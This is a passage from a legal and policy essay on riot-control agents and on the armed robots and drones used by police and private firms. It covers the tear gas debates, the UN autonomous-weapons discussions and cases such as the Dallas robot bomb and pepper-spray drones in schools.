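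The Seattle dispute produced the clearest statement of the case for police tear gas. The US Justice Department argued that without these weapons, officers would have only more dangerous ones and would use more force. Seattle's police chief, Carmen Best, warned businesses that her officers could not safely protect property from a large violent crowd without them.

There is some evidence for the first claim. Haar and colleagues also reviewed injuries from rubber bullets and similar projectiles, and found 53 deaths (2.7%) and 300 permanent disabilities among 1,984 injured people. The death rate for chemical irritants was 0.04%. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since doctors may be more likely to record a bullet wound than a coughing fit, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference. A police force that replaced gas with rubber bullets would very likely hurt people more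 seriously.

Police can also wait, keep their distance, negotiate or arrest the few people who are throwing things. Best's warning was about property, and the rules on police force favour accepting some property damage over injuring people. Gas also reaches everyone downwind, so a fair comparison has to weigh thousands of people mildly hurt against a few badly hurt. Nobody has measured what police do when they can no longer use tear gas, so defenders and critics are both guessing.

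### Tear gas in Ukraine

Tear gas has meanwhile returned to the battlefield. Ukraine accuses Russian troops of dropping tear gas grenades from drones to force soldiers from their trenches into the open, where other weapons can kill them. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW sent experts, and in November 2024 it reported that a grenade and soil from a front-line trench contained the tear gas CS. Two laboratories had tested the samples independently. In February and June 2025, the OPCW reported CS in samples from further incidents. The experts were asked to identify the chemical and did not name the side that had used it.

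At an OPCW meeting, the American representative accused Russia of lying about its use of riot control agents, and the European Union called for the swift identification of those responsible, according to GPS Daily's *US appalled by alleged Russia use of banned gas in Ukraine*. Russia's representative replied that Ukraine was the one using toxic chemicals. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. If that is right, it fits the old pattern of armies starting with irritants and moving on to something worse. Inspectors have confirmed the use of CS, but the chloropicrin accusation rests on intelligence from the United States and its allies.

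### Whether the exception has leaked into war

Police practice has supplied arguments for military use. In February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, complained that his forces were often allowed to shoot a person but not to use a non-lethal agent on him. In 2006 a senior Pentagon official, Joseph Benkert, told the Senate that Americans might find it hard to understand why soldiers faced limits on tear gas when their local police used it "effectively every day". By then, Congress had declared it American policy that riot control agents are not chemical weapons.

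In 1997 the Senate protected President Ford's order and made the president certify that the treaty did not restrict American use of riot control agents in certain peacekeeping operations, even against combatants. Arms Control Law reports no known American use under these terms since the Bosnian incidents of 1997, but warns that counter-terrorism has made policing harder to distinguish from war. In the Moscow siege, for example, the state relied on the police exception in responding to gunmen who came from a war.

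In Ukraine, by contrast, Russia has not claimed that clearing a trench is law enforcement. It denies breaking the ban and accuses Ukraine of doing so, which suggests that it does not expect other governments to accept the law enforcement excuse. Armies also used tear gas in war long before any treaty had a police exception. The exception probably contributed by keeping tear gas available. Every member of the CWC may lawfully make and store tear gas grenades for its police, and a soldier with a small drone can drop one into a trench.

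## Autonomous weapons enter an arms-control forum, 2013 to 2020

Governments wrote the rules on expanding bullets, tear gas and blinding lasers at conferences on peace and disarmament, where they discussed policing only to exempt it or leave it out. Autonomous weapons reached the United Nations through its human rights work. In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports on unlawful killings in war and peace, asked the General Assembly to urgently consider the effects of robotic technologies, "especially but not limited to uses for warfare". In 2013 his successor, the South African lawyer Christof Heyns, presented a report on autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council, whose work covers police forces as well as armies.

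### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

Most of Heyns's 2013 report concerned war. He doubted that a machine could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian or recognise someone trying to surrender. He also asked whether it would be right to let machines kill people even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

He also discussed policing, and *Is the Convention on Conventional Weapons the appropriate framework*, by the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, quotes those passages at length. Armed drones had already spread beyond recognised battlefields, and he warned that governments might use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations or to fight "wars" against drugs. He thought the weapons would have trouble meeting the stricter rules on force that apply to police work. He asked states to stop developing the weapons until they had worked out which ones were acceptable.

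Some states argued that the Council should not deal with autonomous weapons at all, because they were military weapons and so belonged under international humanitarian law (IHL) and in a disarmament forum (Chengeta, 2016, *Can robcop serve and protect within the confines of law enforcement rules*). The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) soon took up the subject. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and set up a formal expert group in December 2016.

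The move had advantages, because the CCW's members include the major military powers. But it narrowed the subject, because the CCW deals with armed conflict and its members agreed to discuss only "lethal" autonomous weapons.

Heyns left the word "lethal" out of the title of his talk at the first CCW meeting, in May 2014. He explained that soldiers who use force on people usually mean to kill them, but police are normally expected not to. A discussion limited to lethal weapons would therefore miss machines that fire tear gas, rubber bullets or electric shocks, which are the ones police are most likely to buy. Maya Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy, adds that the label "lethal" is unreliable. Whether a weapon kills depends partly on how people use it and how vulnerable the victim is, and weapons sold as non-lethal have killed people.

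Heyns told the 2015 meeting that the CCW had no mandate over law enforcement, so unless human rights bodies took up that part of the problem, it would "fall through the cracks". In September 2016, in his last report to the General Assembly, he wrote that if the Human Rights Council did not deal with armed drones and autonomous weapons in domestic policing, there would be "a clear protection gap". He meant that other UN bodies could deal with these weapons in war but none had the same role in policing, not that policing had no law.

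The CCW's expert group increasingly favoured its own forum. In 2019 it listed eleven guiding principles, one of which calls the CCW an appropriate framework because it balances "military necessity and humanitarian considerations", although military necessity plays no part in policing. In December 2021 Israel's delegation asked the group to delete the words "international human rights law" from its draft report, since the CCW was "an IHL-focused framework". India's delegation said it could not accept those words anywhere in the text.

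The main obstacle to CCW rules on policing is that the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block them. Chengeta concludes that the CCW cannot produce such rules unless its members change the convention's scope, but this overstates the legal obstacle, because the 2001 amendment lets later protocols set their own scope.

He is more persuasive about why the omission matters. UN reports have found that police in several countries use force disproportionately against racial and ethnic minorities. A treaty limited to war would not cover policing, where those people are most likely to encounter an autonomous weapon.

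### Why Heyns thought machines had no place in policing

Heyns developed his argument about policing in talks to the CCW between 2014 and 2016. The talks are reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection of the rapporteurs' texts.

His argument started from the duty of police to protect the public, including the people they may have to use force against. Soldiers have no such duty to the enemy. Police generally need to be on the spot to protect people, so even remotely piloted weapons worried him. In October 2014 he told a General Assembly committee that an armed drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", which is to use the minimum force the circumstances require, Common Dreams reported.

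A soldier may shoot an enemy regardless of what the enemy intends at that moment, but a police officer often has to work out whether someone who looks threatening really means to attack. A man holding a kitchen knife may be about to stab his wife, or to put the knife down as an officer has asked. Heyns found it "very difficult to conceive" that machines could establish such an intention with enough certainty to justify deadly force.

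A programmer also has to decide in advance when a machine may use force. That decision rests on guesses about situations that may arise, and it is made before anyone is in danger and before there is any urgent need to decide. Heyns wanted a person to ask, at the time, whether there was really no alternative in that case.

Police officers who kill often say that they feared for their own lives. A machine has no life to defend, and police may not kill someone to save equipment. Killing by a police machine could therefore be justified only by the defence of other people, which requires a harder judgement.

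A state that holds nobody to account for an unlawful killing violates the right to life a second time. Heyns argued that people can answer only for what they control. If nobody controlled the use of force, the victim's family might find that nobody was responsible for the death.

Heyns's last reason was human dignity, a legal right in several human rights treaties. He said a machine that picks out a person by sensor data treats that person as an object and leaves them no hope of mercy or a change of mind. He linked this to the principle in administrative law that officials making a decision about someone must hear that person and apply their minds to the case. Nobody can appeal a shooting afterwards, he argued, so the person must at least be able to appeal to the humanity of the officer holding the gun.

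Heyns concluded that states should ban autonomous weapons without meaningful human control in both war and policing. He also concluded that there was much less room in policing than in war for autonomous weapons that people do control.

His reasons are not equally strong. The claim about intentions weakens as machines get better at interpreting what people do. In his Leiden doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) accepts that autonomous weapons may one day meet the requirements of human rights law. He objects to their regular use in policing on the grounds that people should make decisions that involve complex values.

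The argument about responsibility is stronger. Under police law, it must be necessary to shoot the particular person, and a commander who switched on an autonomous weapon would not have judged whether it was. A government could name that commander to answer for everything the machine did, but the commander would still be answering only for the decision to switch it on.

The argument from dignity is the most disputed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and others have suggested that autonomous weapons could save lives by being more accurate than people. Heyns told the CCW in 2014 that he saw no quick answer if saving lives and preserving dignity really conflicted. A year later he concluded that even if fully autonomous weapons could save lives, "that is a benefit we have to do without". A parent whose child had died because police refused to use a more accurate machine might well disagree, and legal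 argument alone seems unlikely to settle the matter.

The conflict should arise less often in policing than in war, however. A frightened soldier may fire at a stranger at once, whereas a robot can take the risk of going closer and holding its fire until someone shoots at it. A robot controlled by an officer can do the same. Armies want autonomy partly because they expect to lose communications with their machines, but police rarely face an opponent who can jam their signals. In most police work, remote control would therefore provide the same safety and leave the decision with a person.

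### Help that Heyns would accept

Heyns considered some uses of computers to release force legitimate. He gave the example of a hostage rescue, with the Nigerian schoolgirls abducted by Boko Haram in mind. Several snipers each have a gunman to shoot, and the hostages will survive only if all the snipers fire together. A computer connects their rifles and releases the shots once every sniper has a clear line of fire. The computer controls the timing, but people have chosen the targets and decided that shooting them is necessary.

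His test was whether a weapon is a "good tool". To be a tool, it must be something people use for their own purposes and keep under meaningful control. To be good, it must aim at least as accurately as people would without it, and perhaps more accurately, since greater control brings greater responsibility. A machine that fires rubber bullets into a moving crowd fails the first part because nobody chooses the individual shots.

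The test leaves some hard cases undecided. Heyns himself described a machine that recognises a hostage-taker's face and fires the instant he shows himself, faster than any sniper could. The police have chosen the man, but they rely on the machine to identify him. Brehm leaves open the possibility that this is lawful if people supervise the machine constantly and use it only in a very small area and for a very short time. They would have to be certain that it could not shoot the man's brother, or a hostage he had forced to carry a gun.

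### Sentry guns and the duty to judge each person

Brehm tested these ideas on sentry weapons, machines that guard a border or building. Their supporters usually cite the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. They argue that nobody lives there, so a gun may treat anything with the shape and heat of a human body as hostile. "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy," a Samsung engineer said in 2007.

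Brehm asked how this argument applies in peacetime, and found part of the answer in an older automatic weapon, the fragmentation mines that East Germany had fixed to its border fence and that went off when someone touched a wire. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights condemned the use of such devices because of their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", along with orders to border guards to stop people at all costs. It did so even though the East German authorities had marked the forbidden strip and told the population about it.

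But the Court has not ruled out automatic weapons altogether. Turkish forces had laid mines around their station, inside a fence with warning signs, and a boy, Erkan Erol, lost a leg when he followed his sheep into the minefield. In 2006 the judges did not object to the mines themselves, but found a violation because the authorities had not done enough to keep civilians, including children, out of a minefield on the village's grazing land. Brehm infers that a state using a weapon that reacts to everyone must effectively keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill, which is very hard to do.

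Brehm argues that a sensor able to distinguish a child from an armed intruder would not solve this, because the right to life also protects the intruder. In cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, the European Court held that troops had to judge whether lethal force was necessary against a particular person, even if he had ignored a warning, seemed to have a weapon or wore the other side's uniform. A machine that fires at everyone in a category does so without that judgement, however accurately it sorts people. Brehm concludes that outside combat, people must be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged" in every use of force.

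The same duty applies to police tasks in wartime. An army might, for example, put an autonomous gun on the fence of a prison camp, set to fire at anyone who climbs over. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 allows guards to use weapons against escaping prisoners only as an extreme measure and after a warning, and the ICRC's commentary says that guards may not open fire automatically.

Soldiers in combat may attack people by category, so a gun that defends a base on an active front may sometimes be lawful if it operates for a short time and over a small area. But Brehm thinks people must supervise each attack closely enough to notice when circumstances change.

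Her analysis of weapons that stop people without killing them matters more for ordinary policing. Manufacturers were already selling robots they said could intercept or detain intruders. In a demonstration the US Air Force reported in 2004, a patrol robot called Scout confronted an intruder near a flight line and disabled him with pepper spray after he refused its controller's orders.

Brehm requires the same personal control whether a robot carries a rifle or a spray, and rejects the argument that less harmful machines need less supervision. Holding someone for even a very short time can count as depriving him of his liberty, and the state must then justify holding that individual, not just apply a fixed rule to a whole category of people. The force used may also injure or kill him. The European Court has treated tear gas grenades as potentially lethal, and how much force is lawful depends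 on details such as how long it lasts and whom it is used on.

A 2013 case from an airport in Azerbaijan illustrates the practical value of such control. Border officers held a passenger because of a database error. The Court found that this was not a deprivation of liberty because it lasted only as long as the formalities required. Brehm points out that a human official was there to correct the mistake in time.

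In a 2016 article, Chengeta reaches a similar conclusion from the rules on police use of force. He doubts that an autonomous weapon could meet the "protect life" principle, under which police may kill only to save a life. He adds that a suspect is entitled to have a court decide whether he is guilty, and that a machine that kills him permanently takes away that chance. A combatant has no such entitlement before an enemy attacks him.

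Chengeta argues that the question will arise in practice because useful weapons made for war "always find their way" to the police. Tear gas passed from police to armies instead, but the two have adopted each other's weapons often enough to support his prediction.

### What the Human Rights Committee said

The UN Human Rights Committee, whose experts monitor how states apply the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has addressed autonomous weapons twice. In its *General comment No. 36* (2018), on the right to life, the Committee wrote that states developing, buying or selling weapons must always consider the effect on that right. It said that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, and that states should not develop or use them, in war or in peace, unless they have established that the use conforms with the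 right to life and other international law. This position does not ban the weapons but puts the burden of proof on the government.

The Committee went further on demonstrations. In November 2019 its experts agreed that its draft general comment on the right of peaceful assembly must prohibit the use of autonomous weapons at assemblies, although they believed that no such weapons were available yet, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019). But Heyns, who was by then a Committee member and drafted the comment, had told the CCW in 2015 that some systems could already release tear gas without human intervention.

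According to the United Nations record of that discussion, the draft paragraph covered "lethal or less-lethal force", which closed the gap left by the CCW's mandate. The drafters also inserted "meaningful" before "human intervention". Without it, a police force could have complied by having an officer press a button to approve whatever the machine proposed. The United Nations (2020) issued the finished text, *General comment No. 37*, that September.

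These texts have limited legal force. The Covenant binds the states that have joined it, but general comments are the Committee's guidance on what the Covenant means, and Saxon classes them as "soft law". The Committee also reviews how each state carries out its duties, so a government that put autonomous weapons on its streets could expect to have to explain this to the Committee in Geneva. The government could answer that it read the Covenant differently, and the Committee cannot force it to stop.

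The prohibition drafted in 2019 also covers only assemblies, so it does not apply to a robot guarding a prison, a border or a warehouse, where the person facing the machine is usually alone.

### Do the old reasons for treating police differently still apply?

Governments and scholars have defended the older differences between the rules for war and policing with several arguments. Most of these arguments do not support looser rules for autonomous weapons in policing.

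Defenders of police hollow-point bullets say that pistols cause smaller wounds than rifles. That may be a reason to let an officer carry a particular bullet, but the wound is the same whether the officer or a machine fires it. Autonomy concerns who decides to use force, however severe the injury, and a machine firing a very mild weapon could still target the wrong person.

The main argument against using tear gas in war is that it could lead to the use of deadlier gases. Autonomous weapons raise a similar fear, and Chengeta reports concerns that they would make it too easy for governments to use force abroad. That fear may justify an extra rule for armies, but it does not explain why police should be exempt from a rule meant to keep weapons under human control.

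Another defence of tear gas is that it gives police an alternative to shooting. This defence does not apply to autonomy, because police can have a milder weapon and still decide for themselves whether to use it.

The most important argument is the compensation argument, which holds that police weapons are acceptable on the condition that an officer justifies each use of force. An autonomous weapon removes that officer, so a police force that relied on this argument to buy one would lose the safeguard that made its other weapons acceptable. The case for human control is therefore stronger in policing than in war, where the law already allows soldiers to attack people as members of a group.

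Police may well want autonomous weapons, too. They probably had little use for blinding lasers, but they have obvious uses for machines that guard fences and disperse crowds. Heyns told the CCW in 2014 that companies were already promoting robotic platforms for police work, including some to fire tear gas or rubber bullets at demonstrators and others to deliver electric shocks from the air. One remote-controlled model, which could not yet fire autonomously, was marketed for handling strikes at African mines.

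### Whether human rights law is already enough

The best counterargument is that policing needs no new treaty. If human rights law requires a person to judge each use of force beforehand, it already forbids machines that use force without that judgement. Unlike the CCW, it applies at all times, and it covers rubber bullets as well as live ones. A treaty might even do harm, because governments could negotiate a weaker standard or treat the negotiations as proof that the weapons had been lawful until then.

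Much of the evidence supports this reply. Heyns, Brehm and Chengeta all found existing law hard to reconcile with autonomous force in policing, and the European Court's rulings on mines and border guards support the same conclusion. The law is probably clear enough to condemn a police force that lets a machine fire at will into a crowd.

The law is less clear elsewhere. In 2017 Brehm noted that no rule of international law specifically restricted autonomy in weapons, so any prohibition has to come from interpreting existing rules, and interpretations differ. Brehm thinks there is "extremely limited" room for lawful use, while Saxon objects to regular use but not to every use. A government that wanted to buy a pepper-spray sentry could therefore find a reputable lawyer to argue that it was lawful.

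Another problem is that courts apply human rights law mostly after someone has been hurt. Erkan Erol won his case in Strasbourg after he had lost his leg. Arms treaties can forbid states to make or sell a weapon, so that it never reaches the police. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether a new weapon of war would be lawful before they adopt it. Heyns suggested in 2014 that police weapons might need a similar review.

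A ban on a weapon in war might influence the rules for policing. Heyns thought that most weapons banned in war were also unlawful for the police, and UN officials have reasoned this way about blinding lasers. Chengeta counters that tear gas is banned in war but permitted for policing, so a wartime ban does not guarantee a ban in policing. States could also write an exception for law enforcement into a new treaty, as they did for chemicals.

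Britain told the CCW's expert group in 2021 that IHL and existing regulation could deal with new weapons, and Russia took a similar view. Many other states wanted a treaty because they thought general principles were too open to interpretation. That concern applies at least as strongly to policing, where the general principles are stricter but many countries have not written them into their own laws. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) also calls for a treaty, although it reports that autonomous weapons would violate existing rights in war and peace.

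Private guards are the hardest case for the reply. Suppose a company installs a machine that sprays pepper at anyone who climbs its warehouse fence at night. If the police ran it, Brehm's reasoning would rule it out, because no person judges whether the climber is a thief, a lost child or someone running from an attacker. But human rights law does not bind the company directly, so the state would have to protect people through its own laws, which may not mention such machines.

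## Armed robots and drones in police and private hands since 2014

Police forces and companies have used or bought armed robots and drones over the past decade, though the warehouse machine that sprays pepper at anyone who climbs a fence is an invented example. In the best-documented cases, a person still decides when to use force, but that person may be a thousand miles away and have only seconds to decide.

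### Three levels of control

An armed machine has to move, find a person and apply force, and software can take over each task separately. Under remote control, a person does all three through a camera and a radio link. In a machine-assisted system, software steers the machine or points out possible targets, and a person decides whether to fire. An autonomous weapon system does all three once someone has activated it.

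Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) lists Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun as existing weapons with some autonomy. Both are missile defences, so they usually target objects rather than people.

Sales language can make these levels hard to tell apart. A drone that flies itself to an address is "autonomous" in the ordinary sense, even if a pilot operates its pepper spray and decides whom to spray. The level can also change after the sale, since new software could turn an assisted machine into an autonomous one without changing its appearance.

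### Riot drones for South African mines

In May 2014 Desert Wolf, a firm in Pretoria, showed an eight-rotor drone, the Skunk Riot Control Copter, at a security trade fair. It could fire dye markers, pepper-spray pellets and plastic bullets, and it carried loudspeakers, thermal cameras and strobe lights, according to The Independent's *'Riot control drone' that shoots plastic bullets with 'real stopping power'*. The drone and its ground station cost 500,000 rand, then about £27,500. Desert Wolf said it had already sold 25 to the mining industry. The company did not name the buyer, but a director told the BBC that an "international mining house" would use them.

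The company argued that the drone would save strikers' lives. Smith (2014) reported in *Pepper-spray drone offered to South African mines for strike control* that the company's stated aim was "preventing another Marikana". Police had shot dead 34 striking mineworkers at Marikana in August 2012.

Strikers would be safer facing pepper pellets than rifle fire. But the police did the shooting at Marikana, and these drones went to a mining company. The drones could have prevented deaths at Marikana only if the company's guards had used them so well that the police never opened fire. They would also have given the guards a new way to attack a peaceful strike. Tim Noonan, spokesman for the International Trade Union Confederation, raised this danger, calling the order "deeply disturbing and repugnant" and urging governments to keep battlefield technology away from workers and legitimate protests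 (The Washington Times, 2014).

The Skunk was remotely controlled, with one operator to fly it and another to work the weapons. But according to the New Statesman, a single operator could also control a whole formation, and each barrel could fire up to 20 rounds a second. At that rate, one barrel would use up the drone's stated capacity of 4,000 rounds in 200 seconds. Nobody can aim 20 separate shots in a second, least of all while managing several aircraft. The operator would choose to fire into the crowd, but whom the pellets hit would be largely a matter of chance. Remote control therefore does not guarantee that a person chooses each shot, as Heyns asked.

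### The robot bomb in Dallas

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, killed five police officers in Dallas near the end of a protest against police shootings. He held out on the second floor of a community college while police negotiated with him by telephone for several hours. When the talks failed, officers fixed an explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him and set off the explosive. He was the first person an American police force had killed in this way.

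The police improvised the weapon. They had bought the robot, a Northrop Grumman machine, in 2008 for $151,000 to inspect suspected bombs, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). The charge was a pound of C4, a military and demolition explosive, the Daily Herald reported. David Brown, the police chief, said his officers worked out the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. He asked how much explosive they were using, and his only guidance was not to bring the building down.

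Officers chose the man, drove the robot and detonated the charge, so the killing raised no question of autonomy. Brown told reporters that his officers had exchanged gunfire with Johnson and that "other options would have exposed our officers to great danger" (WGBH, 2016). He also said the decision had not been an ethical dilemma for him.

Brown had a strong case. Johnson had killed five people that night and kept shooting, and police said he had material for explosives. Two students were hiding in the building, too frightened to come out. Few people would have questioned a police sniper for taking a clear shot at Johnson.

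But the robot kept its operators out of danger, so only the danger to other people could justify the killing, as Heyns had argued about police machines. In Dallas those people were both the officers surrounding Johnson and the two students, whom the explosion could also have endangered.

Outsiders cannot check how urgent the danger was. In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers, and the authorities withheld the ballistic reports, the negotiation transcripts and other evidence, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). The UN's principles on police force call for independent review of every killing, and this one was reviewed, but the public learned only the result.

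### San Francisco votes twice

San Francisco debated the same weapon in advance and in public. A 2021 California law requires police to get approval from local elected officials for military-style equipment, including robots they already own. The policy that the city's police submitted with their inventory allowed them to kill with a robot in extreme circumstances. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved it on 29 November 2022 by 8 votes to 3.

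The San Francisco Police Department said in its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had no plans to put guns on robots. But a robot might carry an explosive to break into a building with a violent or armed person inside, or to incapacitate or disorient that person. Only the chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise this, and only to save innocent lives. The chief, William Scott, argued that mass violence was becoming more common and that his officers needed a last resort.

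After a week of protests, the supervisors reversed themselves on 6 December. The Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reported that they voted to temporarily ban the use of robots for deadly force and sent the question back to a committee. Some supervisors said the public had not had enough time to discuss it. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023), in force since 22 January 2023, contains the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option."

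San Francisco police still use robots despite the ban. The department owns 17, five of which were out of order in 2023. In 2025 officers used small throwable robots, which carry cameras and microphones, seven times to find suspects during searches and other dangerous operations. There were no injuries or complaints, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). This shows that the robots are useful without the power the police lost, but one year cannot prove that the police will never need that power, because they wanted it for rare disasters.

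A ban on buying armed robots would not have stopped the department from arming a robot itself. At the end of 2025 it held almost 20 pounds of detonating cord and 103 blasting caps, which officers use to break down doors, and two devices that mount on a robot and fire a jet of water to break up suspicious packages. A police force with a bomb robot and a stock of explosives already has the parts of the Dallas weapon, all bought for other purposes. San Francisco's rule works because it covers what officers do with a robot, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on tear gas depend on the purpose for which it is used.

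### Axon's Taser drone

In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 pupils and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, while police waited more than an hour before entering the classroom. On 2 June Rick Smith, chief executive of Axon, which makes the Taser electric-shock weapon, announced plans for a drone to stop such attacks. Fortune (2022) reported that it would carry up to four Taser darts and a loudspeaker for giving orders, and could ram the attacker if the shock failed. Smith argued that, for the time being, only another armed person could stop a mass shooter.

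Axon compared the drone with the sprinklers that contain a fire until firefighters arrive. It described the drone as remotely operated and non-lethal, but PBS reported that police had killed more than 1,000 people with Tasers since 2000. According to Government Fleet, Smith also said that Axon could build systems to "detect, deter, and ultimately stop a shooter". This left open whether a person or software would do the detecting.

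Axon had an ethics board of outside experts and had earlier followed the board's advice to keep facial recognition off police body cameras. According to The Markup (2023), the board had studied a Taser drone for more than a year, but never as a response to mass shootings. Barry Friedman, its former chair, said he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board.

Nine members resigned within days. They accused Axon of "trading on the tragedy" of Uvalde and of a shooting in Buffalo, and said they had lost faith in it as a responsible partner. They feared that the drones would stun innocent pupils or be taken over by hackers. Axon paused the project, and Police Magazine quoted Smith as saying he had meant to start a conversation.

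Axon has since become a large supplier of police drones and robots. In July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, which had previously sold its small indoor drones and ground robots only to government and defence buyers. By April 2025 Axon was offering them to police across the United States (DRONELIFE, 2025). They send live video and sound to officers clearing a building. In November 2026 Axon announced a $1.2 billion deal to become the only seller of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada, according to *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S* (Roebuck, 2026). Skydio's drones can steer around obstacles by themselves, so their flight is partly automated.

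Axon sells these machines for observation, and there is no sign that it has fitted a Taser to any of them. Its ethics board stopped the armed drone only because Axon chose to listen, and its members' resignations did not bind Axon's competitors. Within three years, a smaller company was selling a similar system to schools.

### Pepper-gel drones in schools

That company, based in Austin, Texas, uses two names, Campus Guardian Angel and Mithril Defense. In November 2025 Florida chose three school districts to test its drones, according to the Florida Department of Education's *Guardian Angel Drone Pilot Program Launches in Three Florida School Districts* (2025). Deltona High School, which has about 1,700 pupils, was the first to install them. By July 2026 the company had plans for at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are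 adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). Florida paid $557,000 for its first trial and approved another $564,000 for the next school year. Georgia's legislature set aside about half a million dollars, and the Colorado school is paying for its own drones.

*Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) describes Deltona's plan to install 39 drones, each about the size of a pizza, in armoured boxes in its hallways. A teacher would press an emergency button to alert a control room in Austin, where professional pilots, some of them from competitive drone racing, would take control of the drones. Using the drones' cameras and a detailed map of the building, the pilots would try to reach the attacker within 15 seconds and pass information to the police on the way.

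Once they find the attacker, the pilots are supposed to use force in stages. Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, told Central Florida Public Media (2025) that they sound a siren and order the attacker to drop the gun, lie down and surrender. If the attacker does not obey, he said, they use pepper spray. They can also flash strobe lights or ram the attacker with a drone at 60 miles an hour.

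The drones are remotely controlled weapons. The teacher only calls for help, and a pilot finds the person, judges the threat, gives a warning and releases the spray. This sequence follows the rules for police use of force, but the pilots work for a private company and may be using force on children in another state.

Marston argues that most of the shooting happens in the first two minutes, before police can usually arrive. He compares the drones with sprinklers, as Axon did, and says schools would still need guards, training and efforts to prevent violence. Sheriff Mike Chitwood, whose county includes Deltona, called the drones "the future" after a demonstration.

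Security consultants raised practical objections. Michael Dorn, who has been an expert witness in trials over school shootings, told Blad that attackers move very fast. Several teachers may press their buttons at once, so the pilots may not know where to go. The drones cannot open a closed door, though they carry lances that can break some windows. Curtis Lavarello, who runs another consultancy, worried that a pilot with a split second to decide might attack a fleeing pupil or a police officer holding a gun.

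These mistakes are most likely when the alarm is false, and false alarms are probably much more common than shootings. A good pilot who sees only frightened teenagers will hold back, so it matters a lot whether the company rewards pilots for waiting as well as for speed. Marston has also said that the drones could intervene if a pupil drew a knife in a fight. Fights are far more common than school shootings, so this policy would send out drones much more often, including when a teacher may already be calming things down.

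The company has tested the drones in simulations, but nobody has used them in a real shooting, and the trials will probably not change that. The Washington Post counted 435 school shootings between 1999 and the summer of 2026, or about 16 a year. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools. If each school faced the same risk, the chance of a shooting at any of the nine schools would be about one in 700 a year. Florida plans to measure response times, count violent incidents and ask parents, pupils and staff whether they feel safer. These measures will not show whether a pilot can pick the right person out of a panicking crowd. Drills with actors, false alarms and armed police in plain clothes could at least begin to test that.

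Schools that lease the drones pay about 50 cents per square foot a year, or $100,000 a year for a school of 200,000 square feet. Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, and now campaigns for stricter gun laws, asked what schools would go without to pay for them.

### Less danger, more time, fewer shootings

The main claims police and manufacturers make for these machines are that officers face less risk and have more time to think, and that fewer people are shot.

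The argument that robots make officers safer is sound, and the easiest to accept, because sending a robot into a building first spares an officer that risk. San Francisco's policy allows robots for this purpose, and its police department reported no injuries to officers, suspects or bystanders in the seven times it used them in 2025. Seven uses are too few to prove much, and nobody knows what would have happened without the robots.

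Armed robots and drones give people more time to decide in some situations but not others. At a siege, a robot lets police look around a corner and then withdraw, an option that the rules on police force are meant to give officers. The school drones are marketed mainly for their speed. Their pilots are better protected than a police officer but have no more time, and they see the scene through a camera on a fast-moving drone. In Dallas, the robot's operators were safe, yet the department still killed Johnson with a plan that was about twenty minutes old.

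There is no good evidence that armed robots or drones reduce shootings. The figures that police and manufacturers cite mostly measure how quickly drones arrive. In a trial, police in Oceanside, California, sent drones to emergency calls and halved their response times to the most urgent ones, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). Axon, which sells Skydio drones, says some police forces using them have cut response times by as much as 65%.

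An early view of the scene from a drone could well prevent some shootings. A dispatcher may hear that a man has a gun, and the drone's camera may show that he is holding a phone. Rebecca Mertzig, the police chief of Bellingham, in Washington state, said that her new drones would help officers "send the right response for the situation", according to Police1's *Wash. PD deploys DFR program with assistance from state grant* (2026). To test whether drones prevent shootings, researchers would have to compare police shootings in similar cities with and without them. Data on response times would not be enough, because officers who arrive sooner may also shoot sooner.

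Almost all of these benefits come from the camera, which a drone can carry without a weapon. San Francisco's police flew drones about 1,122 times between January and August 2025, and their policy bars them from using ground robots to kill. A police force that wants to arm its machines therefore has to show what the weapon adds. It might add something important in a school shooting, where a camera cannot stop the gunman, but no one has yet shown that pepper gel would stop him.

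Arming a machine may also change how people behave in front of it. Human Rights Watch warns that someone facing an autonomous weapon may not know how to act, and that software may mistake fear for a threat. The same problem can arise under remote control, since a terrified pupil who runs from a loud drone may look guilty to a pilot watching from Texas.

Cities are also divided over unarmed drones. Leaders in St. Paul, Minnesota, stopped an expansion of their police drone programme in September 2026, according to *St. Paul Leaders Halt Expansion of Police Drone Program* (2026). Oceanside announced two more drones the same month.

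### Does any machine choose its own target?

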